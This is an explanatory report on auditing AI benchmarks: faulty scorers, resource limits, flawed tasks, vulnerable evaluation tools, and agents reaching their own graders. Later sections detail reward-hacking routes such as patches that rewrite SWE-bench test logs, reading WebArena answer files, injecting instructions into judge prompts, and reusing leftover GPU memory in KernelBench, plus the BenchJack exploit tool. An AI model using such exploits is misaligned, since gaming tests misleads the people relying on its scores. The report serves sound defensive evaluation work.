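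A scorer has to find the final answer in a model's output and compare it with the reference answer, and either step can fail without an error message. This happened on a large scale on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models. Its maths test had 1,324 hard problems, and the scorer looked for each answer inside one prescribed closing sentence. A model that solved the problem but introduced its answer differently got no credit. Even when a model used the right sentence, the scorer could misread a matrix or reject 0.333333 when the reference answer was 1/3.

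Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced the scorer and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. The ranking also changed, because the old scorer's fault affected some models more than others, depending on how they wrote their answers. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put the answer in a typeset box that the old scorer couldn't parse, and Qwen models' scores more than doubled. The new scorer may need checking too, since Hugging Face's table of repaired cases shows it extracting 4 from a boxed 41, which is either a typing error or another extraction fault.

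*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) separates the two steps by applying different scorers to the same saved answers. Qwen3-8B produced these answers by attempting each of 500 maths problems eight times. It scored 18.55% with a scorer that looked for a line starting with "Answer:". Accepting boxed answers as well raised the score to 78.15%, and comparing answers algebraically instead of as text raised it to 96.35%.

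The first scorer's 18.55% could be defended as a measure of how well the model follows formatting instructions, though it is useless as a measure of mathematical ability. The prompt told the model to finish with an "Answer:" line, but the model often boxed its answer instead, as it had been trained to do. Algebraic comparison also has a weakness, because a model asked to factor x² − 2x + 1 could repeat the expression unchanged and pass a scorer that checks only whether two expressions are equal.

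The choice of scorer can reverse a finding. The same developers trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly, which also changed how it wrote its answers. Measured by the first scorer, accuracy rose from 18.55% to 84.97% after training, but measured by the algebraic scorer, it fell from 96.35% to 93.00%. Most of that fall was also an artefact, because the algebraic scorer missed some answers written in plain text. With a fourth scorer that recognised those answers, the trained model's accuracy was about 96.2%.

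*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a less obvious fault in CORE-Bench's original grading. The benchmark's developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, which for three runs with mean m and standard deviation s is m ± 4.97s by the standard formula. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, s was zero and the interval shrank to a point, so a tiny difference in a late decimal place counted as an error. This fault and the ambiguous instructions affected eight tasks. The developers removed a ninth because the dataset it needed was no longer online. Corrected grading raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%, but this accounted for only 17 of the 53 points it gained. The rest came from the new scaffold.

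Nobody had noticed these errors when the best agents scored around 20%. As agents improved, bad grading caused a larger share of the remaining failures.

### Failed runs and resource limits

A harness may also record a failure caused by the computer rather than the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* documents this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's engineers had set that amount as both the guaranteed minimum and the limit at which the system kills the container, so a momentary spike in memory could end a run. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

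The engineers then ran the same model under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 points. The intermediate settings suggest that the killed runs do not account for all of that rise. Tripling the limit cut errors to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the killed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the success rate rose by almost 4 points. With more memory, agents could install large packages and run heavy test suites, which made the test itself easier.

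On SWE-bench, providing five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic found that more memory also raised scores across several of its own models, but it has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It recommends setting the guaranteed memory and the kill limit separately, and keeping them close enough that scores at the two settings differ only by noise. It also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Time limits can affect scores in the same way.

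Leaving out failed runs also makes a score uncertain. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on 477 problems could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 the model would have solved.

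METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sets out a procedure for handling failures the model did not cause. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, work around it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is cautious in a test of dangerous abilities, where a high score is the worrying result, but it favors the model in a product comparison. For each run counted as a failure, METR also asks for a summary of why the model failed, which a third party can check against the transcript.

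### Changed data, prompts and settings

Some faults appear only when an evaluator changes something the scorer relies on. In lm-evaluation-harness, the scorer for BBQ, a test of social bias, required answers meaning "unknown" to be at fixed positions in a list. Zhao and colleagues report that it silently misclassified more than 8,000 answers on a dataset with a different distribution of answers. The older model Llama-2-7B scored 61.5% on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA with one of the harness's engines for running models and 7.0% with another, because the two engines handled text under incompatible rules. Two harnesses with different prompt templates and scoring rules also gave users different scores for the same model on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

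Deliberate changes can be just as misleading if readers don't know about them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. In February 2026, one version of the institute's software dropped a competition that had become unavailable. A week later, the next version raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. The institute warns that if an evaluator tested GPT-4o under the old version and GPT-5 under the new one, the extra time could explain some or all of GPT-5's improvement.

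### Security holes in evaluation tools

Some of the registered security holes in evaluation tools are in the scorer itself. Agenta, an open-source platform for building and testing language-model applications, lets users write their own scorers in Python and runs them on its server. A sandbox was supposed to restrict this code, but Agenta had wrongly approved a common numerical library as safe, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2026-27952 Detail*). Any logged-in user could use the library to escape the sandbox and run any code on the server. Version 0.48.1 withdrew the approval, and versions from 0.60 onwards replaced the sandbox.

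OSV's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026), a record in an open database of software flaws, rates the severity of the Agenta flaw at 9.9 out of 10. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) reports no altered evaluation scores, but someone who controls the server could in principle change results or read the reference answers. People who used only Agenta's Python library were not affected.

A patch may fix one flaw and leave a similar one in place. NVD's *CVE-2026-27961 Detail* describes a second flaw, in the way Agenta's server fills in evaluator templates, which remained until version 0.86.8. Users who had upgraded only to the version with the first fix were still exposed. Ragas, a library for scoring systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, had a similar problem. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-45691 Detail*, some versions failed to check web addresses in the material they scored, which let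 an attacker read files on the evaluator's machine. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Ragas package* lists a related flaw from 2026 in a module that the earlier patch had not covered.

ByteDance's reinforcement learning library, verl, has a vulnerability in the function that checks whether two mathematical answers are equal. OSV's *verl's math_equal() Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Unsafe eval()* (2026) reports that this function can run text as code. A maths grader takes the model's answer as input, so the model being scored could supply that text even if it has no other way to alter the scorer. OSV describes the attack as difficult and says ByteDance did not respond to the report.

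### Four checks, in order

Rerunning a known result can reveal faults in evaluation software, and the best result to start with is a published one whose raw outputs are available. Epoch AI, for example, stores the prompt, response and score for every question. A scorer with fixed rules should reproduce the published score exactly from saved outputs, so any difference points to the scorer or its settings. Scores from a fresh run of the model will vary more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found standard deviations above 1.5 points between single-run scores, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. A rerun can therefore differ from the original by four points without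 any fault in the software, but a ten-point difference needs an explanation.

The evaluator should read a random sample of failures by hand and note why each one failed. If none of 30 sampled failures is a correct answer marked wrong or a crashed run, such cases probably make up less than 10% of all failures, because at 10% a sample of 30 would contain none only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). When there are few failures, all of them are worth reading. Automated grading worked for up to 80% of CORE-Bench, and the rest needed manual checks. Any corrections should apply to every model in the comparison, because rechecking only one model's failures gives that model an unfair advantage.

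**The scorer can be tested with answers known to be right or wrong.** Reading the failed answers can't reveal wrong answers that passed. If the reference answers are submitted, they should all pass; if one fails, either it or the scorer is wrong. The same answers written in other forms should also pass. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a benchmark that expected "$5" and rejected "$5.00". Wrong answers and empty ones should fail.

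A bug in Hugging Face's Evaluate library shows why scoring functions should be tested with wrong answers as well as right ones. One function was supposed to compare the area a model marks in an image with the correct area by dividing their overlap by the total area the two cover. Zhao and colleagues explain that it divided by the correct area alone. Suppose an object fills 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image. A perfect answer scores 1 under both formulas, so it doesn't expose the bug. A model that marks the entire image should score 0.1, but the faulty function gives it 1. A user found the bug by comparing the output with an independent implementation, which is also a good check when no trusted answers exist.

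A score depends on the versions of the harness, dataset, packages and model, as well as the prompt template and resource limits, so an evaluator should fix and publish all of them. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user who ran the latest lm-evaluation-harness could not match a posted score and had to ask which version and options the leaderboard used. A ready-made container image fixes much of the software, but only 12 of the 57 harnesses in Zhao and colleagues' study offer one.

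Pinning a version can conflict with security. An evaluator who froze Agenta at version 0.48.1 to keep scores comparable would also have kept its second vulnerability. Evaluators therefore need to upgrade, and they can check whether each upgrade changed the scoring by rescoring the same saved outputs before and after it.

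## Checking the tasks, reference answers and tests

An evaluation framework can run as its programmers intended and still give wrong scores because a task is wrong. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis problems, required agents to save a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script checked for the drugs' ordinary names. An agent that followed the instruction would fail every time. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported the mismatch after the benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks in several rounds.

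### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch errors of this kind. They collected the benchmarks that eight large AI developers cited between January 2024 and March 2025, along with some that had won academic awards, and focused on 17 that test agents. The checklist draws on known problems with these benchmarks, good practice from fields such as software testing, and the team's experience building benchmarks. Its 43 items cover task validity, outcome validity and how openly benchmark designers report weaknesses.

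The team then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the flaws it exposed. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. Scores were wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. In the extreme case, SWE-Lancer, an agent could get a perfect score without completing any task.

| Benchmark | What the scorer wrongly trusted | Effect |
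|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | An unchanged database as proof of a correct refusal | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of airline tasks |
| KernelBench (graphics-processor code) | Random inputs that never vary in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Live websites to keep the same layout | Score 28 points too low on the Chrome tasks |
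| WebArena (web browsing) | Padded or empty answers, and an unreliable judge | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Test files that the agent could overwrite | Up to 100% with no task done |

KernelBench runs an agent's code and a reference program on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. For some tasks, a program can pass this comparison without doing the required computation. One task is to compute the mean of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive shares adding up to 1. The mean is always 1/n, so a program that returns 1/n without computing the softmax gives the right output. In another task, the correct output is 0 whenever the input is below 2. If the random inputs all fall below 2, a program that always returns 0 passes.

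OSWorld instead underestimated agents' performance. Its scorer looked for particular elements on live web pages, and 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke when the sites changed.

A checklist's results also depend on who fills it in. Zhu and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in SWE-bench Verified's implementation, but Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas* that an exploit has since scored 100% on it without solving any tasks. Zhu and colleagues also write in their main text that WebArena's designers had not validated the judge model, but their detailed report gives the benchmark a point for doing so.

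### Agents that do nothing

τ-bench compares the database at the end of a conversation with the expected one and, for some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the airline's rules and declines, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that stops immediately also leaves it unchanged, and since this task requires no particular text, it passes.

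Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time. It still scores 38% on the airline tasks when an agent must succeed in every one of several runs to pass a task.

One way to fix this is to require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it could not help. A simpler fix is to report scores on the impossible requests separately, since an agent that does nothing scores close to zero on the others. Designers could have found the problem by running such an agent before release, but according to Zhu and colleagues, only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, reports a trivial baseline (a search engine).

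An empty run catches only scorers that pass an agent that did nothing. Zhang and colleagues also test scorers with answers that are almost correct. On τ²-bench, they take an agent's run and remove the last action that changed the database. On SWE-bench Verified, they leave out one of the lines that the reference repair adds. They also delete individual checks from a scorer to see whether any verdict changes. If no verdict changes, their sample answers can't show whether the deleted check works.

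### Loose string matching and a lenient judge

Some τ-bench tasks check the reply for a text as short as "4", so any reply containing a 4 passes if the database is also correct. An agent can pass all the text checks by printing the entire database, and one that did so passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. WebArena's loose string matching has the same weakness because it ignores everything around the expected text. Asking for the final answer in a separate field and comparing the whole field would stop an agent from passing by listing everything.

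A judge model can make a different mistake by accepting an answer that doesn't match the reference. One WebArena question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53.

A strict string match would have rejected this answer, but it would also have rejected "1 hour 3 minutes", which is correct. For a question like this, the scorer can convert the answer to minutes and check that the total is within a stated tolerance of the reference. Zhu and colleagues describe only this one case of WebArena's judge missing a simple sum, so their example doesn't show how often this happens.

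### Wrong reference answers

In BIRD, an agent translates questions into database queries, and the scorer compares the results with those of a reference query. One task is to find the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, a query could defensibly return one or both, but the scorer accepts only the result that matches the reference. Other reference queries are wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a check of 500 tasks that found errors in about 12%.

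They use this figure to correct the leaderboard. If e is the share of wrong reference answers and p₀ is the measured score, they estimate the true score as e + (1 − 2e)p₀. The leading system scored 74.9%, so its estimated true score is 0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.749, or about 69%. Once they allow for sampling error, this system could rank anywhere from 1st to 13th.

The formula assumes that a wrong reference answer reverses every verdict. This is reasonable when an agent's answer matches the wrong reference. But an answer that doesn't match may be wrong too, and the formula counts it as correct. This raises the score of T5-Base, a small, old model at the bottom of the table, from 6.3% to about 16%. The method is useful for showing that the ranking is uncertain, but it is a poor substitute for repairing the reference answers.

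### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified came out of a 2024 expert review, in which OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. Each problem received three independent reviews. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% in total. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder.

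OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, this time of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. For example, the tests for a repair to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions this name, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour that the description didn't mention. One such task came from a code change that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The description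 covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. A further 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

These flaws make scores too low because they reject correct work. OpenAI was likely to find flaws of this kind because it audited problems that o3 kept failing. A test that accepts wrong repairs helps a model pass, so it would seldom appear among those problems. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, also caution that a sample chosen by failure can't give a flaw rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

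If those 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that was not explicit in the description, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly when Django, a web framework, had introduced that parameter.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repairs or exact details of some tasks. An overly strict test therefore lowers scores and also favours models that were trained on the answer, since they can supply the detail that the task leaves out.

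OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

### What stronger tests did to the leaderboard

Finding tests that accept wrong repairs requires a different method. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench. When a submitted repair and the reference repair behaved differently, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak. The team also fixed the program that reads test results from log files. The new tests and the fix together exposed 345 wrong repairs that had passed. Correcting these results affected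 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and changed 11 ranks.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found far more. It first generated tests for code that was related to each repair but that the existing tests never ran. It then used a model to write plausible but wrong repairs that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted repairs from the top 30 agents, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from 1st place to 5th, and the runner-up took the lead with 65.4%. All 30 agents changed position, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. The work cost $4.98 per strengthened task, or about $2.50 per task when averaged over all 500.

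Random variation between runs could explain the change in order, because only 2.4 points had separated the top five agents. The fall of 12 to 17 points in their scores matters more, provided the new tests are fair. Yu's team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that could be passed only by copying some peculiarity of the reference repair. They corrected those tests before calculating these results. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues point out, 10.6% is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of valid repairs that the tests reject.

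One of the published examples, a Django task, is debatable. The task is to change how the software passes a database password to another program. The original tests use only text passwords. The new test uses other types, such as a number, and 25 accepted repairs fail it. The issue, as Yu's team summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so OpenAI's reviewers might have said that the test checks for something that isn't in the description.

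Wu and colleagues report that the software in a separate audit, PatchDiff, flagged 260 of 877 accepted repairs because they behaved differently from the reference. When people examined 77 of the flagged repairs, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about 51. Different behavior is therefore a good reason to examine a repair, but not enough to reject it.

### Suspicious patterns in many models' answers

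Exam designers have long looked for questions that strong students get wrong and weak students get right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to models in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's total score summarizes its ability. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is then σ(θᵢ − zⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Greater ability improves a model's chances on every question, so models' results on any two questions should not be negatively correlated.

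In this invented example, 1 means that the scorer accepted the answer:

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation with total | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.66 | −0.66 | undefined | |

Q4 stands out because the two models that fail it, A and B, do well on the other questions. It is also negatively correlated with Q2. One model gets both right (a = 1), two get only Q2 right (b = 2), three get only Q4 right (c = 3), and none gets both wrong (d = 0), so ad − bc, whose sign gives the direction of the correlation, is −6.

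The method's main signal, the tetrachoric correlation, has the same sign. It treats each right or wrong answer as reflecting a continuous underlying trait and estimates how closely the traits behind two questions are related. Truong's team averages each question's correlations with all the others. The team also tests two other signals. One is the correlation between a question and the total score. The other is a scalability coefficient, which compares a question's links to the others with those expected by chance.

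A formatting fault like the rejected "$5.00" can produce a question like Q4. One question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, gives prices in the form $0.25, but the scorer rejected "$7.00", penalising models for copying the question's notation.

Every model failed Q5, so the method has no variation to analyse and can't show whether the question is very hard or its reference answer is wrong. The method can also flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest. Six models would be far too few in practice, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* provides tables of results for 180 models and 21,905 questions.

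The flags only help experts decide which questions to check first. For each of nine benchmarks, reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and grading errors. Two medical professionals checked the medical questions, and a native speaker checked the Thai exams. The highest share of flagged questions with a real flaw, for any of the nine benchmarks, was 84% (42 of 50). This share depends on how common flaws are in the benchmark. About 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K had flaws, nearly all of them grading errors, so reviewers would have found many even by choosing questions at random.

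### What each kind of review costs and misses

| Method | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Three reviews for each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and at least six for each of 138 in 2026 | Unstated assumptions that seem obvious to someone who knows the solution, and contradictions between files |
| Model-assisted review | Under $15 for 50 complex tasks, plus experts' time to check the findings | Tests that cover too little |
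| Statistical flagging | About a minute of computing per 1,000 questions, if many models' answers are already available | Questions that every model passes or every model fails |

Tu and colleagues' tool, BenchGuard, gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings together, and asks it to find contradictions. ScienceAgentBench's creators confirmed 12 of the defects it found. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together identified 20 of the 24 problems that experts had corrected. Tu's team did not measure how many of the tool's other findings were false alarms, so the time experts spend checking them could cost far more than the $15 for running the tool.

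Truong's team also tried using a model as a first reviewer. OpenAI's o1 examined those first 100 GSM8K questions, reportedly with 98% precision, which would mean that 98% of the questions it flagged were flawed. But only 30 of the questions were flawed, so a single false flag would have brought precision below 97%. The figure is more likely the share of all 100 verdicts that were right.

OpenAI used both AI agents and human engineers to check SWE-bench Pro for broken tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken. Five engineers reviewed each of the same tasks separately and classified 249 as broken. OpenAI reports that the largest difference concerned tests that cover too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

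Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so neither could find flaws in the other 445. An evaluator can look for such flaws by also giving experts a random sample of unflagged tasks. The sample should include tasks that most models pass, because a test that accepts wrong work produces no failures to investigate.

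## Checking whether an agent can reach its own grader

Even with sound tasks and fair tests, a score means little if the agent can change the test results or read the reference answers. Agent benchmarks are prone to this weakness because grading usually involves running code the agent wrote, often on the machine where it worked. An evaluator can check for it before testing any model by tracing the trust boundaries, which are the points where data the agent controls enters the scoring process.

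### Drawing the boundary

The evaluator first lists what the agent can read, write and run, then everything the scorer reads or runs to produce a score, such as test files, logs, reference answers and web pages. Anything on both lists is a possible way to cheat. The agent may be able to fake a success if it can write something the scorer reads, and it can copy the reference answer if it can read it.

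An agent can also reach its grader indirectly. An agent that cannot edit a test may be able to replace a program the test calls, and code the agent wrote can act again when the scorer runs it, after the agent has stopped. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. One task asks for a program that works in both Python and C. The tests run the Python version first and the C version second, in the same environment, so the Python version can swap the compiled C program for one that prints the expected answer. The submission then passes even if its own C version prints nothing.

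The table applies the method to SWE-bench and to WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks.

| | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read | The bug report and the project's code | Web pages, and local files through the browser |
| The agent can write | A patch that adds or changes files in the project | Its final answer, and content on the practice websites |
| The agent can run | Any code in its patch that the tests load | Browser actions |
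| The scorer reads | A log of test results | The final answer, web pages, and files holding the reference answers |
| Overlap | The log, because code in the patch can change what goes into it | The answer files, and pages the agent can alter or choose |

A check can start with where the framework runs its scoring code by default. According to Houlamy and colleagues, Inspect keeps its scorers outside the agent's sandbox, but a scorer that has to run the agent's code typically does so inside that sandbox, with whatever files and processes the agent left there. METR's Task Standard runs the scoring code in the agent's container and relies on separate user accounts to isolate it from the agent. SWE-Lancer reuses the agent's machine for grading. In all three, sound scoring code may still measure things the agent controls.

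### Test results that a patch can rewrite

A SWE-bench agent submits its repair as a patch, a list of changes to the project's files. The harness starts a fresh container, applies the patch, restores the official test files and runs them. It then searches the log for lines showing that the required tests passed.

The fresh container removes anything the agent left in its workspace, and restoring the test files undoes any edits to them. However, the harness keeps new files that the patch creates. The test runner automatically loads a certain kind of configuration file if the project contains one, and code in that file can change the outcome reported for each test. Wang and colleagues made all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified pass with only nine lines of code. The harness should not have relied on a log written where the agent's code was running.

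The harness's developers knew of a related problem. Houlamy and colleagues cite a code comment warning that a patch can print false passing lines, and they note that the harness catches these lines only if the test command also ends with an error. A proper fix requires something outside the container to compare the program's outputs with the expected ones.

A separate container therefore helps only if the evaluator also controls what enters it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) traced known exploits in 178 versions of tasks from three benchmarks and determined which exploits a separate grading environment would have stopped. Separation would have removed the exploit route in 82% to 95% of the tasks where an agent could see hidden material, alter the scorer's files, slip in undeclared files or supply the score itself. It would not have removed any exploit routes where the scorer treated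 a crash as a success or where the success criterion was too weak. In one theorem-proving task from Terminal-Bench 3, the grader was properly separate, but the submitted proof file could turn off the check that made a proof trustworthy.

### Answers that a browser can open

WebArena has 812 tasks on practice websites, such as finding a shop's best-selling product. Each task has a configuration file that specifies what the scorer checks and includes the reference answer in plain text. These files were on the computer that ran the agent's browser, which could open local files as well as websites. The designers had assumed that agents would use the browser only on the web, but an agent could open its task's file, read the answer and submit it.

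For 335 of the tasks, the scorer only compares text, so copying the answer is enough. Others require the browser to finish at a particular address, which the file also lists. Wang and colleagues report that their exploit passed all 812 tasks, but part of that result depends on help a tested model would not normally have. For tasks where the scorer checks a page for certain content, they used a stand-in website that repeated it. For tasks graded by a judge model, the program standing in for the tested model also intercepted the request to the judge and returned a favourable verdict.

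Storing the answers on another machine or blocking the browser from opening local files would fix the main flaw. Isolating the scorer's process would make no difference, since the agent never needs to access it.

### Answers left in a graphics processor's memory

A list of the files and folders an agent can reach can miss memory that its code shares with the grader. In the original version of KernelBench, the reference program ran just before the agent's code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) explains that when a program releases a block of graphics memory, the system may give the same block to the next program that requests one, without erasing it. The agent's code could request space for its output, compute nothing and return the block with the reference program's answer still in it. KernelBench also rewards speed, so this code would score very well.

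In *KernelBench v0.1*, the benchmark's own team at Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists this among the common kinds of reward hacking it has seen. The flaw can also reward an honest mistake. According to *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained on KernelBench tasks, a program that correctly computed only part of the output would still pass, because the leftover answer filled in the rest.

The scorer did not check that the agent's code had computed the result in the output block. *Kevin* fixed this by running the agent's code before the reference program. If a task runs several trials, each one also needs new inputs, because the reference answer from an earlier trial could still be in memory.

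### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of reward hacking, sorted their causes into eight classes, and turned those classes into a checklist for benchmark designers.

| Class | Example | Mistaken trust |
|---|---|---|
| V1. Isolation failure | A SkillsBench agent has full control of the container where the tests later run | The programs that run the tests are still the original ones |
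| V2. Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public code repository includes 5,000 questions with their answers | The agent will not find them |
| V3. Remote code execution | AgentBench's scorer for database tasks can run an agent's answer as code | An answer is only data |
| V4. Prompt injection into a judge model | WebArena inserts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it starts and ends | The judge will not follow instructions in the answer |
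| V5. Weak string matching | Some WebArena tasks accept a long list of values that includes the right one | Text that contains the right value gives it as the answer |
| V6. Gaps in the evaluation logic | Terminal-Bench passed runs that produced no test results at all | If no test failed, the agent did the task |
| V7. Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE takes the score from a file in a folder the agent can write to | Only the grader wrote the file |
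| V8. Excessive permissions | AgentBench's database worker can control other containers on the host computer | Powers the task does not need are harmless |

An isolation failure requires the agent and the scorer to share an environment, but remote code execution can happen even when the scorer is on another machine, because the agent's answer can still run there as code. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves, but they make other flaws worse. In AgentBench, an answer that runs as code could take over the host computer because the worker has excessive permissions.

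The classes overlap, so counts of flaws by class are approximate. Wang and colleagues, for example, label the flaw in SWE-bench Verified as untrusted output in their summary of results, as an isolation failure in their list of examples, and as both untrusted output and a logic gap in their detailed account. The classes also come from past incidents, so a new kind of benchmark may have flaws that fit none of them. In the Terminal-Bench task with two programming languages, for instance, one test case interferes with the next, a problem that Houlamy and colleagues treat as a separate class.

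### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

Wang and colleagues built a tool called BenchJack to search for these flaws automatically. It gives a coding agent (Claude Code in their study) instructions in stages and passes the results of each stage to the next.

**Reconnaissance.** The coding agent reads the benchmark's code and finds the official command that starts an evaluation, the scoring functions, the task files, the environment where agents run and any judge model. It marks where an agent's output enters the scorer, lists every task by its identifier and estimates what the benchmark costs to run.

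**Flaw scan.** The coding agent then checks for each of the eight classes of flaw and records it as present, absent or uncertain, citing the supporting file and line. For each flaw, it notes the affected tasks and one of four severity levels. Conventional code scanners help with patterns that a text search can find, such as a function that runs text as code, but they are much less useful for logic errors, which the agent has to find by reading the code.

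**Exploit construction.** Finally, the coding agent writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The agent runs the program, studies the tasks that still fail and improves the program. Following a second set of instructions, the agent checks the program against the rules and lists only the tasks that the program actually passed.

The last stage provides the strongest evidence because a working exploit changes a score that anyone can read, whereas a claim that a flaw exists may be mistaken.

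### What counts as a fair exploit

Without restrictions, the coding agent could edit the scorer before the evaluation starts and appear to prove that any benchmark is broken. Wang and colleagues therefore require the exploit to stay within what a tested model could do in a normal run. It must start the benchmark with the official command, leave the benchmark's code unmodified until the evaluation begins, and not depend on a mistake by the person running the evaluation.

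The exploit must also use the benchmark's standard agent program if a working one exists. BenchJack replaces only that program's model with a stand-in that returns prepared responses. If there is no working standard agent, the exploit may have no more tools than the benchmark's example agents. It may not use memorised answers, download files, or assume that the answers or the benchmark's source code are on the machine.

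One published exploit appears to break the rule on downloads. MLE-bench creates its hidden test sets by splitting public data from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, with a fixed random seed. Anyone with the original data can repeat the split and recover the hidden labels, even if the folder containing them is locked. BenchJack's exploit did this for 74 of 75 competitions, but it had to download the original data first. Wang and colleagues mention that repeatedly querying a grading server inside the agent's container also wins gold medals, but they do not give this method's success rate across the benchmark.

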